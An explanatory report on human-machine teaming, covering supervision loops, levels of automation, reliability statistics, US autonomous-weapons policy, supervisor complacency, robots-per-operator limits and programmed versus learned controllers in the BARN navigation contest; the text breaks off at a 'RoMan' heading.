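# Human-machine teaming: how training and supervision shape what autonomous systems can safely do

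## What human-machine teams, training and supervision are

Human-machine teaming is the study of people and autonomous machines that carry out a task together. The machines are mostly robots, vehicles and aircraft. The field draws on robotics, psychology and several decades of studies of human crews, many of them military.

One example illustrates most of the vocabulary. A rescue worker with a laptop stands at the entrance to a disused mine tunnel. A four-legged robot is 300 metres inside, mapping the galleries and marking anything on its camera that might be a trapped person. The robot's software chooses its footing and route. The worker watches the map, and when the robot stops at a flooded passage, she looks at the camera image and sends the robot another way.

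Worker and robot form a human-machine team: one or more people and one or more machines whose actions depend on each other in a shared task. The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research with military use in mind, builds on an older definition of human teams, which asks for common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Interdependence does most of the sorting. A soldier may lean heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map without forming a team with them, and several people who each report to one officer and get separate orders don't form a team either. A member need not work the way a person would. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with trained dogs and with drones, and nobody needed the dog to search by human cues. (Whether "teammate" is a good word for a machine is a matter of dispute.)

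In teleoperation, by contrast, the worker would control the robot's every movement herself with a joystick. Unattended automation is the other extreme. A pump in the same mine, for example, switches on when water lifts a float and off when the float drops, with nobody watching.

Researchers have not settled on one name for this middle ground. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, list ten related terms. They reserve "human-autonomy teaming" for machines with high autonomy and rate plain human-machine teaming "low to medium". That distinction is hard to apply in the mine, where the robot's autonomy jumps whenever the radio drops out, so this report uses "human-machine team" for both. It is more useful to ask whom a machine is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do, two questions the National Academies committee takes from earlier work. The robot has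 a great deal of autonomy in placing its feet but none in calling off the search.

### Supervision and the loop

The rescue worker is the robot's supervisor, the person who watches a machine act and can stop, correct or redirect it. Any such action is an intervention, whether she hits the stop button, changes the route or takes over with the joystick. Sheridan and Johannsen described this job in 1976 as supervisory control, in which the person sets the goals, monitors whether operations are normal, diagnoses trouble and steps in when something goes wrong.

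A person needs more than a stop button to supervise a machine effectively. The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group that listed five conditions for meaningful control over a machine. The person needs freedom of choice, a way to affect what the machine does, time to use it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the machine will behave. In a mine, time is probably the first condition to fail. If the picture reaches the laptop three seconds late and the robot walks at a metre per second, the robot is three metres past where the worker sees it.

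People describe the supervisor's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The worker is *in the loop* if the robot waits at every junction until she approves a passage. She is *on the loop* if the robot proceeds by itself while she watches and can stop it. She is *out of the loop* once the robot has walked out of radio range with orders to explore and come back in an hour, because she can no longer change what happens.

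The Pentagon's categories for weapons are roughly parallel, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can run by itself while an operator stands ready to intervene, and an autonomous one, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The article's example of Anduril's Altius drone shows that the label depends at least as much on how people operate a machine as on the machine itself. The Altius can execute a whole mission cycle by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator *on* the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts a person *in* the loop.

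In on-leash supervision, the supervisor can intervene at any moment and gives the machine more freedom only when its record is good enough. For example, the worker might approve every junction in the first week and only the flooded ones in the third. In remote assistance, a distant person responds to a machine's request for help or suggests a path, but does not drive the machine. For example, a robot that nobody watches might send a picture to a control room when it is stuck.

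### Levels of automation

The three positions around the loop are coarse. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a finer scale in 1978, in a report on undersea vehicles that people controlled from a distance. Researchers still use its ten levels, usually in the wording that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave them in 2000. Applied to the robot's choice of passage at a junction, they come out like this:

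| Level | What the computer does | In the mine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The worker picks a passage and steers into it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen shows every open passage |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the two widest |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen highlights one |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The robot enters after she presses "go" |
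| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot enters after ten seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The robot enters and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The choice sits in a log she can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the software selects the event for reporting | A message appears only for passages the software rates as unusual |
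| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The robot explores with no link to her |

Up to level 5, the worker is in the loop. At levels 6 and 7, she is on the loop, provided the stop button works. Levels 8 and 9 are harder to classify because she can't easily stop an action she hasn't been told about.

The scale rates one decision, but a robot makes many kinds, and averaging their levels into a single number for the whole robot would be meaningless. The 2000 paper's main addition was to split the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The mine robot scans the walls without help, so acquisition is near the top. Its software flags warm shapes as possible survivors, but the worker confirms each one, which puts that choice around level 5. Walking is close to level 10, because nobody can place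 four feet on rubble by remote command.

The National Academies committee thinks the scale has also misled readers into believing that more machine control must mean less human control. A robot that walks well by itself may give the worker more control over the search, because she can attend to the map.

### Three things called training

"Training" is the most slippery word in the subject, because engineers, instructors and team researchers each use it for something different.

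For an engineer, training means fitting the machine's policy, which changes the robot but not the person working with it. A policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, into motor commands. Engineers train it by adjusting the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its output matches a set of examples or earns a high score, called a reward, in practice runs that are often simulated.

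For an instructor, training means teaching the person. The rescue worker learns what the symbols on the screen stand for, which surfaces the robot handles badly, and how to stop it. Team researchers would call most of this *taskwork*, the knowledge of equipment, procedures and their limits that a job requires.

The worker and the robot also practice as a pair. After a dozen runs, she may know that a two-second pause at a doorway is normal and a ten-second pause means trouble, and she may have learned when to send a correction so that it arrives in time to help. This is closer to *teamwork*, which the National Academies committee describes as an understanding of roles, dependencies, communication and information flow. Practice builds her mental model, which is her working picture of what the robot will do next. It can also produce calibrated trust, meaning reliance on a machine that matches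 how reliable it is in the situation. The robot changes too if the engineers use the records of these runs to update its policy, but in many teams only the human adapts.

One of these kinds of training can undermine another. A software update may improve the policy but leave much of what the worker learned out of date. A claim that "training improved the team" therefore means little unless the reader knows who or what changed.

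### Programmed and learned behaviour

Programmed behaviour comes from rules, models or planners that engineers have written. If the mine robot stops whenever its body tilts more than 30 degrees, an engineer chose that limit, and another engineer can check it in the code.

Learned behaviour comes from a model whose parameters engineers have fitted to examples or to reward. In a walking robot's gait controller, many parameters together produce a workable step on loose gravel similar to that used in training, but no line of code contains a rule for gravel. Engineers mostly have to test the controller on wet clay to find out what it does there.

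Most robots combine programmed and learned behaviour. A robot for the mine would typically use a learned model to sort the ground into safe and unsafe, a programmed planner to find the shortest safe route, and a learned gait to walk it. Engineers may add runtime assurance to the whole system, which is a programmed monitor that overrides a controller when it is about to break a stated safety limit. Whether programmed or learned behaviour is more reliable is therefore usually a question about one part of a robot and about how the parts fail. Programmed parts tend to fail on cases that nobody foresaw, and learned parts on cases unlike their training examples. A difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in is called distribution shift.

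### Reliability as a rate

A robot's reliability, unlike its weight, depends on the conditions in which it operates. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on artificial intelligence in US national security, defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The memorandum uses a separate term, robustness, for maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Operating conditions are the places, weather, tasks and traffic for which people have tested and approved a machine.

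Some invented figures show how much hangs on them. Suppose the mine robot falls once per 100 km in dry galleries and once per 5 km in wet ones. On a test route that is 95% dry, the expected rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195 falls per km,

or one fall about every 51 km. Send the same robot into a mine that is half wet and the sum becomes

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.105 falls per km,

or one about every 9.5 km. Nothing in the robot has changed. A published figure of "51 km between falls" would be perfectly honest and would still mislead the second mine's rescue team by a factor of five.

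Short records are also misleading. A robot that has a one-in-twenty chance of falling on each run would still complete sixty runs without a fall nearly 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60 is about 0.046).

The safety of a supervised machine depends on the rate of errors that nobody catches, which is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the supervisor misses. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous error every 50 km and the worker catches nine in ten, so that one error gets through every 500 km. An update then cuts the robot's errors to one every 200 km. The worker, who now rarely sees an error, starts reading her messages and catches only half. One error now gets through every 400 km, so uncaught errors are 25% more frequent even though the robot makes a quarter as many errors. Researchers call the worker's behavior complacency, meaning that a person checks a machine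 less because they have come to expect it to work. Whether real supervisors slacken by that much is an empirical question, but the example shows why testing the machine alone can't establish how safe the team is.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has written this into policy. Its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, governs autonomous functions in US weapons and replaced a first version from November 2012. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the mine robot. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis from before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human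 in the loop" never appears in department policy.

The central paragraph requires that weapons go through rigorous hardware and software verification and realistic testing, and that the department establish training, doctrine and tactics for the system in question. The testing and the training are both needed to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against an adversary who adapts. Screens and controls must be readily understandable "to trained operators", so the design standard also assumes training.

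In the directive, the Department of Defense also assigns responsibility for training individuals and for the collective training of units and staffs. Collective training is close to having people and machines practice together, though it is unclear from the wording whether the machine takes part. The department also treats a system's reliability as depending on conditions. Officials must watch for changes in a system's design or operating environment that require more testing, and an approved autonomous weapon may need a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially.

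Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review if they engage objects rather than people. The exemption has good military reasons, since nobody can deliberate over an incoming missile, but it covers the cases in which a supervisor has the least time to supervise.

The 2023 wording may already have changed. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It also called for standard testing methods and a curriculum for the people who will use the systems. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgment.

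It is also easier to require tested machines and trained people than to get them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, of ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. The office assessed the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from the directive. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

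## When to supervise closely and when to let a machine act alone

Many of the arguments about how closely a person should watch a machine appear in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about automated process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that engineers often automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator must still watch for trouble and take over when it comes, and automation makes people worse at both.

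Watching an automated system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not attend effectively to a quiet display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can copy out readings without taking them in. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that a slow leak shows up only once it is out of control. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and she can't check in real time that it is following its rules, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

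Taking over from an automated system is also hard. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but this skill fades without use, and someone who has only watched for a year may overshoot and set the process swinging around its target. She also knows too little about what the plant has been doing. Operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. And she has to take over when something is already wrong and the job takes more skill than usual.

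Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for part of every shift or practice on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so instructors have to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as drilled responses. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her advice on when to rely on a person depends mostly on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can run for several minutes while a person works out what is happening, that person can handle it. If a failure unfolds in seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. A walking robot that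 can stop where it stands is therefore an easier case than a drone with a failing motor, which can't just stop in midair.

Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next), generalised these observations in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She described an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of its situation and less likely to be able to take over. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, attributes this to complacency, excessive trust and boredom. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley extended the claim to learned behaviour, arguing that a supervisor's job is the same however engineers produced the behaviour.

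### The failures that get through

Endsley's claim is about the supervisor. Whether the team becomes less safe is a further question, which turns on the product from the mine example:

unhandled failures = machine failure rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so one task in 10,000 ends in an unhandled failure. If a new machine fails a tenth as often, but the supervisor becomes less vigilant, as Endsley would predict, and catches only half of the failures, then one task in 20,000 ends in an unhandled failure. The team is still twice as safe as before.

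If failures stay equally harmful, an update makes the team less safe only when the share of failures missed grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. With the mine robot described earlier, errors fell fourfold but the share the worker missed rose fivefold. If a supervisor misses 10% of failures, that share can rise at most tenfold, so a machine that fails a tenth as often can't make her team less safe. If she misses only 1%, the share can rise a hundredfold. The conundrum therefore matters most for small improvements to machines that people supervise very well.

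The share of failures a supervisor catches can also drop when the supervisor hasn't changed. For example, a machine might fail ten times in 10,000 tasks, and the supervisor might catch the nine obvious failures but miss the subtle one. If an update eliminates the nine obvious failures, the machine fails a tenth as often and the share caught falls from 90% to zero, but one failure still gets through, the same number as before.

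A failure counts as caught only if the supervisor notices it, works out what to do and does it in time. If she manages each step nine times in ten, she catches 73% of failures. The formula also leaves out the harm she does by interrupting a machine that was working properly, which can be considerable if she grabs the controls of a vehicle at speed.

Supervisors' logs record interventions, which are a poor guide to either term in the formula. In the invented figures below, logged interventions fall from 90 to 45 per 10,000 tasks, which could have happened in two ways.

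| | Failures | Share caught | Interventions | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| After, with a better robot | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| After, with a less attentive supervisor | 100 | 45% | 45 | 55 |

The log is identical in both cases, but the number of missed failures differs by a factor of eleven. Trust makes the intervention count even harder to interpret. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich found that people often step in before a robot is in difficulty, for example when they see it heading into a dead end, and noted that people who distrust a robot step in much sooner. Interventions can therefore fall because a nervous supervisor has relaxed, even though the robot hasn't changed and no harm results. Counts of interventions per mile in driverless cars are hard to interpret for the same reason.

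Someone other than the supervisor can tell these cases apart by reviewing recordings of a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened. In 1,000 recordings, the reviewer should find about five missed failures if the supervisor has become less attentive, and perhaps one or none if the robot has improved. It is quicker to plant artificial faults and see whether the supervisor notices, but Bainbridge warned that this will make operators stop trusting the system.

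### What a clean record proves

On-leash supervision widens a machine's freedom as its record allows, so somebody has to decide how long a record is long enough. If a machine fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that still sits reasonably well with a clean record:

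(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in some procedure and might conclude that it never happens. The rule works for n above about 30.

If a machine completes n tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure, or ten months at 100 tasks a day. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to about 47,000 tasks.

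The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, and is usually well above the true rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining such bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. If a robot's arm and gripper have each completed 30,000 tasks without a failure, adding their bounds gives one failure in 5,000 tasks. But if they did those 30,000 tasks together, the bound for the pair is one in 10,000, because the pair has also completed 30,000 tasks without a failure.

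The most important thing to know about a clean record is whether it measures the machine alone or the machine with its supervisor. If a supervisor was watching during the 30,000 tasks, and "clean" means that nothing bad happened, the record measures the two together and puts a ceiling of one in 10,000 on the rate of unhandled failures. If the supervisor was catching 90% of failures, the machine itself could be failing once in 1,000 tasks, and removing her would make accidents ten times as frequent. Such a record is good evidence for continuing supervised work but poor evidence for ending supervision. A record can support unsupervised work only if it counts every necessary intervention as a failure.

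The tasks also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the robot did the 30,000 tasks over 100 days, 300 a day, and conditions that day, such as damp or dust, determine whether it succeeds. In the extreme case there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out what testers may claim when one run's result can depend on the last. In its autonomous-vehicle scenario, even one additional failure greatly increases the number of runs needed for the same confidence.

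Developers can unintentionally make the test's statistics misleading. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that they may already have tuned a system to pass the test. A machine that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If a company tests twenty versions with that failure rate and keeps any that pass, it has a 64% chance of ending up with at least one "proven" machine.

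Strictly speaking, each software update resets a robot's track record to zero. A company that updates its robots monthly and completes 5,000 tasks a month can therefore never show a failure rate below about one in 1,700 from the current version's record alone. Resetting the record is too strict if the update only changed the colour of a status light, but about right if it replaced the walking policy. Changes in operating conditions also undermine the earlier record, as the dry and wet galleries showed.

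Thirty thousand tasks is more than most robot projects can afford, and one way to need fewer is to bring in other evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) and a later version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), do this with a conservative form of Bayesian inference. The developers state an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate they tried to achieve, and their confidence θ, before testing, that they achieved it. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits these beliefs. For a record with no failures, it puts all the doubt just above the rate p that the developers want to claim, where a clean record does least to rule it out. Their confidence that the true rate is no higher than p comes to roughly

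θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

Suppose developers aim for one failure in 100,000 tasks but only need to show that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000. If they start out 90% confident that they met their goal, they need about 8,300 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident in the weaker claim. If they start at even odds, they need about 32,700. Higher initial confidence reduces testing by over 24,000 tasks, so developers need to justify it, and the 2019 paper suggests using simulation or formal verification of the vehicle's safety subsystems. That favours programmed parts, because engineers can verify a programmed monitor more easily than a learned gait.

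### How many robots one person can serve

Close supervision takes a lot of a person's time, and much of the appeal of autonomy is that one person might look after several machines. Olsen and Goodrich called the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once *fan-out*. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) estimated fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to its best.

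robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the mine robot can explore alone for six minutes and then needs two minutes of the worker's attention, she can attend to three other robots while it explores, for a total of four.

Crandall and colleagues offer this as an upper bound for robots that are identical and independent, so that no robot's performance depends on another's and none can do another's job. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the worker to serve all the others. She also needs time to remember what a robot was doing when she turns back to it. If each switch takes thirty seconds, the limit falls from 4 to 3.4, or three robots in practice. The times are also averages, but robots get stuck at unpredictable moments, and if two need help at once, one has to wait.

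The ratio is also easy to inflate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but also makes the job take longer. Accepting worse performance lengthens neglect time too. Extra robots can also stop being useful before the worker runs out of attention, when they crowd a narrow space or outnumber the things to find.

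*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) finds that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. If the robots can manage for six minutes but the worker checks each one after two, her fan-out, the number of robots she can handle, is two. If she thinks they can manage for ten, they spend four of those minutes stalled or doing something worse. In an experiment that separated the two quantities, both of the most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. As the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability widens, actual fan-out falls further below the upper bound. So besides safety, calibrated trust affects how many people a company has to employ.

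None of these models gives the number of robots one person can supervise safely. At a fan-out of four, the worker is busy every minute and each robot is unwatched for three quarters of the time. She will catch failures that a robot reports or that are still visible when she checks it, but she will miss most others. Supervising more robots therefore lowers the share of failures caught in the earlier formula, even if her attention never lapses. Giving one person more robots makes sense where the robots fail slowly and can stop by themselves, which is also where Bainbridge would have relied least on a person.

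### Humans as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks it is a mistake to treat the supervisor as someone who arrives once the machine is finished, as the discussion so far has done. He writes mainly about soldiers working with learned systems whose workings nobody can follow in detail, and he suggests that they think of themselves as handlers, as a soldier handles a combat assault dog.

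Wood observes that people trust dogs, and each other, without seeing inside them. A handler trusts his dog because he has watched it learn and make mistakes, and he has a feel for when it is likely to misbehave. An army can't hand a trained dog to a stranger and expect the same results. Wood concludes that an AI system's eventual handlers should be present while engineers train it. They should know what data went in, what errors came out and how the engineers corrected them. He also wants handlers to try to trick or "break" the system, so that they learn its limits at first hand.

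In the field, the handler decides when to let the machine act alone and is responsible for what it does. An officer may order a strike, but the handler must judge whether using the system there would be lawful, and must halt it if not. Afterwards, the handler helps the technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. Wood sees this as a reply to worries about "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

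Wood himself lists several ways the analogy breaks down. When a dog panics, only one dog fails, but a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. Machines err because of bad or poisoned data, programming errors or enemy jamming, rather than the fear or frenzy that leads dogs to err. A machine's mistake may also be a sign of a wider defect, whereas a dog's is usually isolated.

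A handler's attachment to a machine is also a danger. Wood repeats press reports from 2009 of a bomb-disposal soldier who, in tears, carried a broken robot into the repair shop and asked for "Scooby-Doo" to be put back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Armies buy such robots so that people don't have to take those risks. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into a vehicle shortly before use, so that the handler can sacrifice the vehicle without losing the partner. He doesn't expect the tension to go away.

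The main question is whether familiarity with a machine lets a handler predict its rare failures, since a machine reliable enough to act alone has only rare failures left. Suppose a handler has watched 3,000 tasks. He has seen a failure that occurs once in 100 tasks about 30 times, and may well have learned what precedes it. But there is only a 26% chance that he has seen a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and seeing it once would not teach him much about what precedes it.

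A hunch about a rare event is also usually wrong. Suppose a very good handler has a bad feeling before 80% of failures and before only 1% of the tasks that would go well. In 10,000 tasks with one failure, he has about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 correct ones, so fewer than one hunch in a hundred is right. He should still stop every time if stopping takes ten seconds, but if it means abandoning a rescue or leaving a convoy exposed, he will learn to ignore the feeling.

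Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity may not directly make a system predictable, and that people also need some technical knowledge. Endsley's 2023 paper is more discouraging. People have to build their understanding of a learned system from experience, and that understanding is often wrong. Unlike a dog, the system can also change through an update that its users don't notice. People can't easily tell when they no longer understand it, either. Endsley cites her own meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between how aware people were of a situation and how aware they thought they were.

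Trying to break the machine is the part of Wood's proposal that best addresses this problem. If deliberate attacks make a one-in-10,000 failure a hundred times as frequent, the handler will see it about 30 times in 3,000 tasks. That is a large gain, but he will see only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to provoke, so Bainbridge's point about unknown faults still stands. The networking that worries Wood is also useful. A hundred handlers with identical machines would together see 300,000 tasks, including about 30 instances of the one-in-10,000 failure. A new handler would learn more about rare failures from a shared log of those instances than from years with one machine.

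Familiarity may also help the handler judge whether today's surroundings resemble any the machine has encountered before, which is easier than predicting a particular failure. If the place is unfamiliar, he can decide to supervise the machine closely without knowing what might go wrong. Holding him responsible is also easier to defend on this reading. It seems fair to blame him for sending the machine somewhere new without checking whether it had encountered similar surroundings, but not for failing to predict something he had a one-in-four chance of ever having seen.

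### Teammates, tools and humanwashing

Wood says that handlers should regard these systems as teammates rather than tools, because somebody who thinks of an unpredictable system as a tool will be careless with it. His advice is about the handler's attitude, and he doesn't claim that the machines are agents.

Olsen and Goodrich took the opposite view two decades earlier. They wanted "effective servants" that do what people want when people want it, and measured a robot by how much human attention it saved. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) defend a version of the tool view on moral grounds, arguing that if an AI system remains a tool under effective human control, people can trace responsibility for what it does back to a person. Their definition of control requires people to understand the system, be able to intervene in it and remain accountable for it. They would set a machine's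 authority according to risk. It would have full autonomy in routine work such as data entry and work under human supervision when risks are moderate, but in surgery or the use of weapons it would only support the person who makes the final decision.

The tool view deals better with the case of the soldier running through gunfire, since nobody should risk a life for a tool. It doesn't require complacency either, because people are careful with chainsaws and still treat them as tools. But matching supervision to risk runs into the problem Bainbridge described, that a person may not have time to check the machine's decision. If a rule reserves the decision to fire at an incoming missile for a person, that person may just press a button on the machine's advice. Wood and the defenders of the tool view agree that a person must be in charge and answerable. They disagree about which word for the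 machine makes that person more alert, and only experiments can settle that.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, distrust the reassurance that both camps offer. Humanwashing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does. They distinguish a control loop, in which a person's instructions change what the machine does, from an information loop, in which the person is only kept informed. The "human in the loop" label can also have legal advantages, because some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", and a nominal human reviewer may be enough to remove them.

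Adding a person doesn't automatically help. A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can outperform the person and still do worse than the machine alone. Combinations lost performance where the AI was better than the person and gained where it wasn't.

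Wilson and colleagues aim their critique mainly at systems that make decisions about people. They accept that a supervised robot can have a real control loop, in which a person receives sensor readings and sends back instructions. But a rescue worker whose stop command arrives after the robot has fallen has, in practice, only an information loop. Their test is to establish what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it, and it applies easily to robots too. Here, "human in the loop" is a claim about the share of failures the person catches, so a manufacturer who has never measured that share has no safety figure for the team.

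Wood's handlers should be tested the same way. He gives reasons to expect that they would catch more failures than ordinary supervisors, but no measurements. A trial could give two groups the same machine and the same hours of practice, let only one group attend the machine's training and try to break it, and then count the failures each group misses.

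## Tests of programmed and learned robot controllers

The number of failures a supervisor has to catch depends first on the robot's controller, the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can program a controller, train one or combine the two methods. A fair comparison requires running the controllers on the same robot through the same obstacles, and a yearly contest, the Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge, has come close to that since 2022. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest, and the organisers' report on each later contest has the same title.

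The contest robot is a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle with a top speed of 2 metres per second. Its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, scans a 270-degree arc in a single plane. The robot has to cross a field of cardboard boxes to a given goal without hitting any, often with only a few centimetres to spare.

### From sensing to motion

A typical programmed controller for this job repeats the same steps many times a second:

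1. The software marks the lidar readings on a grid map and enlarges each obstacle by a safety margin called the inflation radius.
2. A search algorithm finds the shortest free route across the grid to the goal.
3. The software samples combinations of forward speed and turning speed, and calculates the curve the robot would follow under each.
4. It discards the curves that hit an obstacle and scores the rest on progress, clearance and smoothness.
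5. It sends the best-scoring combination to the wheels.

Teams vary the details. One entry in the 2025 contest averaged the ten best curves instead of picking one (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). But every version depends on numbers people chose, such as the inflation radius, and an engineer can find out afterwards which step rejected which curve.

LiCS, a learned controller from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), uses a neural network in place of steps 3 and 4. According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2024), the team ran the programmed controller that had won the 2023 contest in simulation and recorded its sensor readings and speed commands. They then adjusted the network's parameters until its output matched the recorded speeds, a method called behaviour cloning. In use, the network receives a lidar scan and a nearby point on a programmed route, and outputs a forward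 speed and a turning speed without calculating a curve or checking one for collisions.

A well-known weakness of cloning is that a small error can take the robot to a spot that the original controller would never have reached, and the recordings then contain no example of how to get back. The KAIST team dealt with this by adding random noise to the original controller's commands while recording. The noise pushed the simulated robot off course, so the recordings also included recoveries.

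Reinforcement learning does not require an existing controller to copy. In 2022, a team from Temple University entered DRL-VO, a policy they had trained by trial and error in a simulated lobby with 34 moving pedestrians. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal, moving smoothly, avoiding fixed objects and staying clear of people's future paths.

### Failures and repairs

Programmed controllers fail when they meet a case that nobody wrote a rule for. The 2025 winner, a team from Michigan Technological University, started with a controller that could steer and change speed but could not stop or reverse, even just before a collision. The team fixed this by adding a rule. If an obstacle enters the "Safety Bubble", a zone in front of the robot, the software overrides the main controller, stops the robot and backs it up.

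Often the rule exists but contains the wrong number. The University of Virginia's team found that the inflation radius was one of the most critical settings in the 2025 finals. If it was too small, the robot risked hitting boxes, and if it was too large, the software found no way through and the robot got stuck. Changing a rule can therefore cause trouble elsewhere, but engineers can usually work out where. If they add two centimetres to the radius, for example, the narrowest gap the robot will enter becomes four centimetres wider.

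A learned controller can fail on input unlike its training data, and its output may not reveal the failure. The network still produces a forward speed and a turning speed, but they may be wrong. To fix this, engineers collect examples of the new situation and retrain the network. Because the same parameters control behaviour in every situation, retraining that improves a walking robot's step on wet clay may worsen its step on gravel. Engineers therefore need to repeat the old tests after retraining, as well as run new ones.

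When DRL-VO kept hitting boxes in the 2022 finals, the Temple team couldn't retrain it on site because reinforcement learning needs too much data. Instead, they programmed a backup that turned the robot toward open space whenever it came too close to an obstacle, so that its surroundings would look more like those in training. This helped in some places, but the team couldn't find one group of settings that got the robot out of every bad position without sometimes creating a new one.

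Robots with programmed controllers and robots with learned ones both got caught in loops that year. A robot would detect an imminent collision, turn, back up, set off again and detect the same collision. Two teams with programmed controllers fixed this by changing settings, and Temple fixed it by changing when the backup took over.

### RoMan

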